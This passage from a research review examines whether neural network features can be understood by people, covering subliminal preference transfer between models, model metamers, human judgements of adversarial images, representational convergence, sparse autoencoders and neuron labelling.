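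They also thought that this explained why the effect did not pass between different models, since the vector's influence on numbers would differ from one model to another. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that it does pass between them, though usually much more weakly. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small language models, that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

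| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The rise is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Results would rarely exceed the controls this often by chance, so even the bottom row shows a real effect. In another model family, OLMo, the rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they differed in both starting weights and training text. Preferences also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. Shared starting weights therefore make transfer stronger, at least in Pythia, but transfer can happen without them.

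Tang and colleagues then tested which property of the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers and made new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, the random sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model. In OLMo, they kept 5 to 36 per cent. So in some models, much of the signal is a simple property of the data that anyone could find by counting. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models trained to follow instructions, so the order seems to matter more in those models.

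A person who had the counts would still not know that they meant "owl". The unusual frequencies are in the data, but their connection to owls comes from the models, since nothing about owls makes one number more common than another. The weaker transfer between unrelated models suggests that they share some of these arbitrary connections, perhaps because they learned from similar kinds of text. By contrast, the faint pattern that Ilyas and colleagues added to a picture of a cat helped new networks, including networks of other designs, to recognise real deer, so it must correspond to something in ordinary pictures of deer.

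Researchers can sometimes use a model to recover the hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues did this by searching for a prompt that would explain the teacher's data. Without using that data, the paper's own method identifies the trait the student has acquired by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the original model.

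## Comparisons between networks and human observers

Researchers often decide for themselves that a perturbation is invisible or that a fragment of a photograph is meaningless. Psychologists can test these judgements by giving people and networks the same task. The results need to be compared with chance, because people who have to choose from a short list will often pick the network's answer by guessing.

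### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

A network that used only the cloud meter described earlier could not always tell a blue wall from a blue sky. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such confusions in real networks. They recorded the values that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same values. They called the result a model metamer, after the term perception researchers use for physically different stimuli that look identical to people. Each later stage depends only on the one before it, so the network also gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

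About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They could recognise metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance by the last ones. This happened with all ten standard image networks, five of which were trained on especially large datasets. Two speech networks gave a similar result when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 possibilities. Metamers from networks trained without labels were little easier to recognise, so labels can't be the only cause.

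Other networks usually failed to recognise these late-stage metamers too, and mostly failed on the same ones as people. Many of the confusions are therefore specific to one network, unlike the perturbations that transfer between networks. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though those from late stages remained harder than photographs. Robustness alone doesn't explain the improvement. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of one modified network much more often than those of another that resisted perturbations equally well.

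A metamer shows which differences a network ignores, but not exactly which features it uses. A unit that responds to dogs' ears in every ordinary photograph may also respond to a certain patch of noise, because the training photographs never contained that noise. The name "ear detector" would then be accurate only for ordinary photographs. Passing the metamer test would also prove little, since a network that merely copied its input would pass. Feather and colleagues can't rule out that each person has private metamers too, because nobody can measure a brain's internal values precisely enough to make them. They think this is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since changing how networks were trained and designed removed some of the networks' private metamers.

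### Texture, shape and features that people ignore

The best-known mismatch between networks and people involves features that anyone can name, shape and texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks tended to go by the texture. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues measured it in two much more accurate networks. A convolutional network scored 41.7 per cent, and a network built on self-attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, scored 46.9 per cent.

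Training a network on photographs repainted in random styles increases its shape bias, because texture becomes a poor guide to the label. But Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of networks trained this way no better than those of ordinary networks. A network can evidently rely on shape, as people do, and still classify noise as an object that people do not see in it.

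A network may prefer shape for a different reason than people do. In 2022 experiments on "feature blindness", Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks new categories that several features predicted. People learned from only one of the features. The researchers suggest that a network's preference for shape comes from the statistics of its training pictures, while the human preference comes from limits on perception and thought. If so, a network's preference could disappear when the statistics change.

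In these results, people overlooked even some of the better predictors, so a feature's absence from human judgements doesn't show that it is unintelligible. People might recognise it easily once someone pointed it out.

### Which of three objects is the odd one out?

To compare a wider range of features, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million human answers. For each answer, a participant saw pictures of three objects, from a set of 1,854, and picked the one least like the others. The researchers worked out equivalent answers for VGG-16 on 20 million sets of three, using the values in the layer just before its output. For each pair of pictures, they multiplied the corresponding values and added up the products. The pair with the largest total counted as the most similar, and the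 third picture was the odd one out.

The researchers then looked for a short list of scores, or dimensions, for each object that would predict the choices. They needed 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly semantic, such as "food-related", mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. The dimensions from people were mostly semantic, whereas the network had far more visual and mixed ones.

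The experts couldn't classify 6 of the network's 70 dimensions and 5 of the 68 human ones. This is good evidence that a network trained only to label photographs acquires many features that people recognise. But it probably overstates how recognisable the network's features are, because Mahner and colleagues required each object to have only a few scores, none of them negative, partly to make the dimensions easier to interpret. The 70 dimensions also left about 16 per cent of the variation in the network's similarities unexplained, and some of that could come from faint, scattered features.

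The names of the dimensions were also approximate. Human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55 across all pairs of objects. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, and correlations for the rest declined gradually. One network dimension looked like "animals" when the researchers inspected its highest-scoring pictures, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. The corresponding human dimension did not have these errors.

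### Guessing the machine's label

Networks also give confident labels to pictures that seem to show nothing. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess these labels. Most of their eight experiments had about 200 online participants, who saw, for instance, a golden blob that a network had labelled a bagel. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of participants guessed better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, about 90 per cent still did.

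Those percentages count people, and a person could be counted as agreeing with the machine after matching its labels on very few pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that with 48 pictures and 48 labels, two matches were enough, and half of the participants with exactly one match were also counted. By that method, about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would have been counted as agreeing. None of the 335 real participants matched the machine on half of the pictures.

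Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed. The last column below shows this agreement corrected for guessing, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). This is the share of labels people would have to know to reach the observed agreement if they guessed the rest at random.

| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Chance | Beyond guessing |
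|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Same patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Same patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner, two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
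| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The first and third rows use the same pictures. If people had recognised what the network found in half of them, they would also have picked the right label from a list of 48 about half the time, but they were right one time in ten. With two options, a person can often rule one out. For example, a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even if it doesn't look much like a bagel.

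Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing harder alternatives. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano, people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When the alternatives were random, agreement was 49.8 per cent. The network's confidence had been above 99 per cent with all 1,000 of its labels available. The researchers also made new pictures resembling static, and people matched these to their labels no better than chance.

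Zhou and Firestone note that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A standard classifier can't make this distinction, because it too must choose, spreading its confidence over a fixed list of labels. The experiments show that some odd pictures contain features of the class that people can see, such as red cross-hatching that resembles the stitching on a baseball. For many others, the network's confidence depends on something people don't notice or don't consider enough to identify the class.

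### Perturbations that sway people

A harder test is whether people respond to perturbations that leave the original object clearly visible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision, then made perturbations that caused all ten to misclassify images. The changes were quite large, at 32 levels out of 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

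People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, but any added noise might have that effect. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its general appearance but meant it had almost no effect on networks. On pictures of cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. Veerabadran and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and report an average rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

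In another condition, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the label that the perturbation favoured, which simple damage to the picture would not explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In one experiment, they showed nearly 400 people two versions of the same photograph (of an omelette, for example), one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people picked the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who just picked the cleaner picture would score 50 per cent overall, because the same picture can't be the right answer to both questions.

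When no channel changed by more than two levels, people made the choice the perturbation predicted 52 per cent of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3 per cent of the time. After correcting for guessing, people responded to the perturbation in about 4 per cent of trials and the network in about 71 per cent. Larger changes affected people more, and across changes of 2 to 16 levels they made the predicted choice about 56 per cent of the time on average.

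Human vision registers some of these patterns, but only weakly. People may register them partly because the perturbations contain faint versions of familiar features. Participants found perturbations made with the self-attention network more convincing than those made with the convolutional one. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, which people use constantly. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude more broadly that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images.

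Responding to a feature still falls far short of recognising it. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time can't name what influenced their choice or reliably find it in a new picture, so the feature remains unintelligible to them even though it affects their judgement.

### Are networks converging?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, the proposal suggests that networks and people would converge on similar representations, and the paper offers measurements as evidence.

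The main measure of similarity between two networks is based on which pictures each network represents similarly. Suppose both networks process the same 1,001 pictures. For each picture, a researcher lists the ten others whose internal values in the first network are closest to its own, does the same for the second network, and counts the pictures on both lists. The score is the average count divided by ten. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those able to solve more tasks agreed more with one another. They also gave pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and found that better language models agreed more with the image networks, although neither kind had to be trained on the other's data.

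The highest of these scores across pictures and text was only 0.16 out of 1. The score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, which is 0.01 in the example with 1,001 pictures. A score of 0.16 in that example would mean a real but very partial resemblance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

Their theoretical argument concerns systems that learn which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity such a system gives to two observations a and b approaches

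log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

plus a constant. If two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 4 whether the system learns from photographs or from text. But this requires every observation to preserve all the information about the event behind it. A caption doesn't do that. It leaves out the JPEG settings and the exact red value of each pixel, so agreement between pictures and captions can come only from information they share. A high score would tell us little about whatever else the image network uses.

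Arranging colours by how often they appear together in photographs, or by how similar the contexts of their names are in text, produces roughly the same arrangement as human colour perception.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once, and these give two unrelated networks a higher score when each layer has more values. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks 2,304.

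Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and recalculating the score each time. They counted only agreement above what shuffling usually produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the whole arrangement disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbourhood measure.

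The remaining agreement between image and language models is mostly about broad groupings. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that they agree on these almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but less well on the order of items within a class. The neighbourhood score also drops as the collection grows, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the measure itself. The test is much stricter in a huge collection, where a dog's ten nearest neighbours may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, rather than just other dogs as in a small collection.

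The measured agreement between language and vision models also depends on the captions used. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that some language models represent different captions of the same scene more consistently than other models do, and that correcting for this changes which models appear closest to vision. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) uses clean, informative captions and still finds that more capable recent models agree more across pictures and text, though much less than models of the same kind agree with each other.

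Even perfect agreement would not show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the problem, from the philosophy of mind, that correlations can't establish whether an internal state represents one thing or either of two. The animal dimension that also responded to cages is an example. Two networks that both confused animals with cages would agree on every picture.

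### Agreement with people

Networks can agree closely with one another while interpreting pictures differently from people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 strange pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label more than 90 per cent of the time. A network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected if the person had guessed among the four labels offered. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

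If brains and networks are converging on one representation of reality, changes that bring networks closer to each other should also bring them closer to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this prediction for brain recordings. The evidence from human behaviour is less favourable. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

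Other results depend on what researchers compare. Veerabadran and colleagues report that larger networks trained on more data recognise distorted pictures better, sometimes better than people do, but still make systematically different mistakes. Feather and colleagues found no link between a network's accuracy on unusual pictures, such as line drawings, and how well people recognised its metamers. Mahner and colleagues found a smaller visual bias in CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, than in networks trained only on labels. There is therefore clearer evidence that greater accuracy has brought networks' answers closer to people's than that it has brought their features closer. All of these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't directly test the newest models.

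Matching human judgements may sometimes depend more on reweighting a network's existing features than on adding new ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements from one dataset to learn a linear transformation that reweights and mixes the values a network already computes. This substantially improved the match with human judgements on two other datasets, so the networks must already have contained much of the information people used, but weighted it differently. The match also varied by subject, with the networks representing food and animals well but not objects connected with royalty or sport.

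## Inspecting trained networks and naming what is found

Researchers can also look for intelligible features inside a network. They record its internal values while it processes pictures or text, and check whether any of those values vary with something they can name.

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the search. As Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, a program finds the regions of pictures to which a neuron responds most strongly, compares them with regions that another program has marked as showing a particular thing, and names the neuron after the best match. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to classify scenes and found neurons that responded to aeroplanes, which help to identify airfields and hangars. The network had learned this intelligible feature even though "aeroplane" was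 not one of the labels.

The program can only choose names from a fixed list, so it can't identify a feature that isn't on the list. A person looking at the pictures may also choose the wrong name, because the same region fits several descriptions. Räz suggests that where people see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The two descriptions differ only for pictures of planes without such a tube, or of tubes that aren't planes.

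Another method, feature visualisation, adjusts a synthetic picture until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. Without constraints, this can produce meaningless patterns much like adversarial perturbations, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Many of the results are easy to interpret, but Räz warns that the constraints may introduce artefacts. The constraints also make people more likely to recognise something in the picture, whether or not the neuron's response depends on it.

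### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons seem to represent several unrelated things. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks. In superposition, a layer can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of their values.

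Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores three features. A cloudy sky has the direction (1, 0), a lit screen (−0.5, 0.87) and a dog (−0.5, −0.87). A picture with both a cloudy sky and a lit screen produces the sum, (0.5, 0.87). To measure cloudiness, the next layer multiplies these values by 1 and 0 and adds the results. It gets 0.5 instead of 1 because the screen contributes −0.5. This interference matters little if the features seldom occur together, so the network can gain more from storing an extra feature than it loses. But neither neuron has a single meaning, and the second, for example, goes up for screens and down for dogs.

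A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the original features. It approximates the layer's values x by a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present. The sum has many more features than the layer has neurons, so many combinations could produce the same values. In the example, (0.5, 0.87) could mean cloud 1 and screen 1, or cloud 2, screen 2 and dog 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Training therefore minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the total of the f's. Cloud 1 and screen 1 has the lower penalty, since its total is 2 instead of 5. Some versions instead fix the number of features that may be active at once.

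The method has found many features that people recognise. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reviews work from 2024 in which the AI company Anthropic applied it to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to errors in computer code or to sycophantic praise. Many responded to their concept in several languages, and in pictures as well as text.

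Researchers can also test whether a feature affects the model's answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, it recommended walking. They then set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value, and the model recommended walking across the bridge. This is better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the model can use the feature.

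A sparse autoencoder does not recover everything, however. Anthropic's researchers believed that a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger than the 34 million in theirs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model performed when the best autoencoders of the time replaced its values at one layer with their approximation. The model usually became only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but a set of well-named features can still leave out much of what the model needs.

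The features also depend on the autoencoder. The known problems that Barez and colleagues list include features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random weights. If one autoencoder finds a feature and another doesn't, it is hard to know whether the original network uses it.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Some researchers now think the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition does not explain its best-known examples. In 2019, Cammarata had helped find a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. When Cammarata looked again, no later neuron used that combination to recover the car. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had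 seemed interpretable. In a network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

The estimates for language models have changed just as sharply. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its loosest measure. For Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata considers the positive and negative values of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

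Some apparently unrelated responses make sense once their history is known. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other responses make sense once researchers look at their effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

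These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and says the figures change with how weak responses are treated. Weak responses matter because a network can add up many signals that are almost useless individually, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pixel channels.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model depends on weakly active neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the examined neuron values to zero each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. So most of this model's performance does not come from adding up huge numbers of weakly active neurons. This is good evidence against one way the model could rely on unintelligible features, but it does not rule out another, since a strongly active neuron can itself respond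 to a faint pattern in the input.

The result came from one model, which already switches off most of its neurons for any given piece of text. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest. A full account of how a model predicts one token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in the account has a good name.

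### Where a feature responds and what it is

A researcher who calls a feature interpretable may only mean that it seems interpretable to them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether other people could understand the features of six vision transformers, a type of image network. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S had learned from pictures with human labels. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures paired with text.

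Earlier studies used an easier test. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a neuron and pictures that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could answer by elimination. For instance, if the pictures that hardly activated the neuron all showed corn, a person could reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the neuron responded to.

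To check, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These contained little or no information about the neuron, so people should have scored about 50 per cent. For the network ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0 per cent over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, another vision transformer, 46 people scored 53.6 per cent over 1,840 trials. The original study had found ResNet-50 slightly more interpretable, with a score of 83 per cent against 80 for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when those scores are measured from the new baselines, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. As with the guesses about machines' labels for odd pictures, choosing correctly between two options doesn't show that a person understands the feature.

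For the new test, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's final internal values. Each autoencoder had 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S) and used 38 of them to describe each small patch of a picture. They took one picture from each of 559 broad groups of objects and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of it. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different features per network.

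Participants saw nine natural pictures that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it responded in each, and a synthetic picture made to activate it as much as possible. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

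The score for a click depends on how the feature's response at that point ranks among all the pixels in the picture. Let p be the share of pixels with a weaker response than the chosen one, and m the share with a response below the picture's average. The score is

- 50 · p / m if the response at the chosen point is below average;
- 50 + 50 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a spot with an average response scores 50, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If 70 per cent of the pixels have below-average responses, a click that ranks above 91 per cent of pixels scores 85. A score of 86 therefore doesn't mean that people were right 86 per cent of the time.

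They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the pictures that activate the feature, measured using a network that compares text with images. A description paired with an unrelated picture scores about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Where (50 = chance) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
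|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could often tell where a feature would respond, which is good evidence that all six networks have features people can learn to recognise. But both label-trained networks scored higher than every foundation model on all three measures of understanding. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since people were most confident about DINOv2's features even though DINOv2 had the lowest scores for location and agreement.

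Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly because they have features that are useful but hard for people to understand. The models' features may also have seemed harder to understand because the test pictures came from ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels are likely to develop features that match the named objects in those pictures, while the foundation models had to learn about many other things too.

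More capable networks were not more interpretable. Colin and colleagues compared the three measures with accuracy in classifying pictures, dividing them into regions, and grouping the parts of an object, and found no statistically significant correlation. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. With only six networks, however, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, and the correlations with classifying pictures and dividing them into regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The study therefore doesn't support the hope that better networks will automatically become easier to understand, but it can't rule out that they become harder.

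Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. One was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The stronger was how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the picture, which had correlations of between 0.82 and 0.99 with the three measures. This may be partly because a widespread feature leaves people with no obvious place to click, but concentration also predicted how well people agreed in their descriptions, which doesn't depend on clicking. The study probably didn't include extremely widespread features, such as a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, because Colin and colleagues excluded features active in more than 10 per cent of all patches.

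### Labels written by language models

People can't inspect millions of features, so researchers often ask a language model to label them. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the feature's score.

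Ronge and colleagues tested features of this kind in Llama 3.1, an open language model. They reproduced Anthropic's basic results, including changing the model's answers by strengthening a feature. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Some features also became active unexpectedly. The coffee feature in the paper's title, for example, responded to coffins, perhaps because the two words share their first four letters.

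A label can score well despite errors like this. Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 passages, of which 980 are about coffee and 20 about coffins. The label "coffee" fits 98 per cent of them, and a test on a few dozen passages might include none about coffins. Suppressing the feature to block discussion of coffee could then interfere with discussion of funerals.

The most accurate recent labels are for neurons. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions are therefore informative, but random passages are an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "places in America" would probably also do well, since few random passages are about American places. Passages about other American places,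 such as Utah, would be a harder test.

Tigges and colleagues also ran two more demanding tests of the descriptions. In one, they switched off a neuron and replaced its values with ones predicted from its description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. In the other, they used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The neurons' strongest responses are therefore largely predictable from a short text, although AI systems rather than people made the predictions.

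Labels based only on the input can also miss how a feature affects the output. Shone and Dunlap checked an existing automatic description of the neuron that makes "John" more likely, and it described what activated the neuron without mentioning John. Ronge and colleagues therefore adopt two conditions from Freiesleben for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and changing the part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

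### Finding structure in unreadable numbers

A list of numbers that looks unreadable can still contain something people understand. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use pairs of letters as an example. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1), which is easy to read. Replacing each pair (a, b) with (2a − b, a + 3b) turns CA into (5, 6) and AC into (−1, 10). These numbers look arbitrary, but anyone who knows the formula can recover the letters and their order.

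McCoy and colleagues looked for structure of this kind in seven language models. Their method treats a sentence as a set of items with roles. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Simply adding up a vector for each word would not distinguish this sentence from "dogs chase cats". They instead multiply every number in an item's vector f by every number in its role's vector r, written f ⊗ r, and approximate the model's internal values as

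W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W and b rescale and mix the result, as the formula for the letter pairs did.

When they replaced a model's own values with the results of this formula, the model's behaviour changed little. They could also edit the values for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is one of the field's strongest successes because the formula is short, is made of familiar parts, and can replace the model's own values without breaking the model. The tasks came from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, where people had already described the structure that a good answer requires, but nobody has a comparable list of items and roles for the texture of a photograph.

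### Looking only for what people already know

McCoy and colleagues had an idea of what they were looking for, as researchers usually do. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's internal values. If a probe can tell from these values whether a sentence is in the past tense, the values contain information about tense. Barez and colleagues report that research of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in networks. They also warn that researchers need to consider carefully what the presence of this information implies. A network may contain information about clouds without using it, and its output may still depend on the pixel.

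A related method measures whether a concept is associated with a particular answer. Räz describes how a user collects examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and random pictures for comparison. The program finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets' values in one layer. The concept's vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. The program then checks how closely the vector lines up with the direction for a class, such as "zebra". The user can choose any concept, but the examples may share more than the user realises. Because a probe is itself a discriminator, it can learn a shortcut, as the network can. If all the striped objects were photographed outdoors, for example, the vector may partly represent daylight.

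Other researchers build the concepts into the network from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores each concept in a fixed list, such as "yellow beak" or "webbed feet", and its last layer uses only those scores to choose a species of bird. People can then see which concepts led to an answer, but not how the network arrived at each score. The part that detects webbed feet learned from labels like any other discriminator, so it might use the water in the background or a pattern that nobody can name.

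Prototype models have a similar weakness. They explain an answer by pointing to a similar part of a training picture, so a model might label a bird a gull because its wing looks like a gull's wing in one of those pictures. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *MonoQPM* that people often can't predict what such a network will treat as similar. They cite a study by Baniecki and Biecek in which a network's only prototypes for birds were pictures of cars. Its explanations had the right form but gave people no idea why the network had chosen one bird over another.

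Norrenbrock and colleagues start with a network that describes each class by at most five features, and they split the features that respond to unrelated things into narrower ones. They do this without asking whether a feature matches a human concept. When they trained such networks on a mixture of birds and cars, the method split every feature that covered both into one for birds and one for cars.

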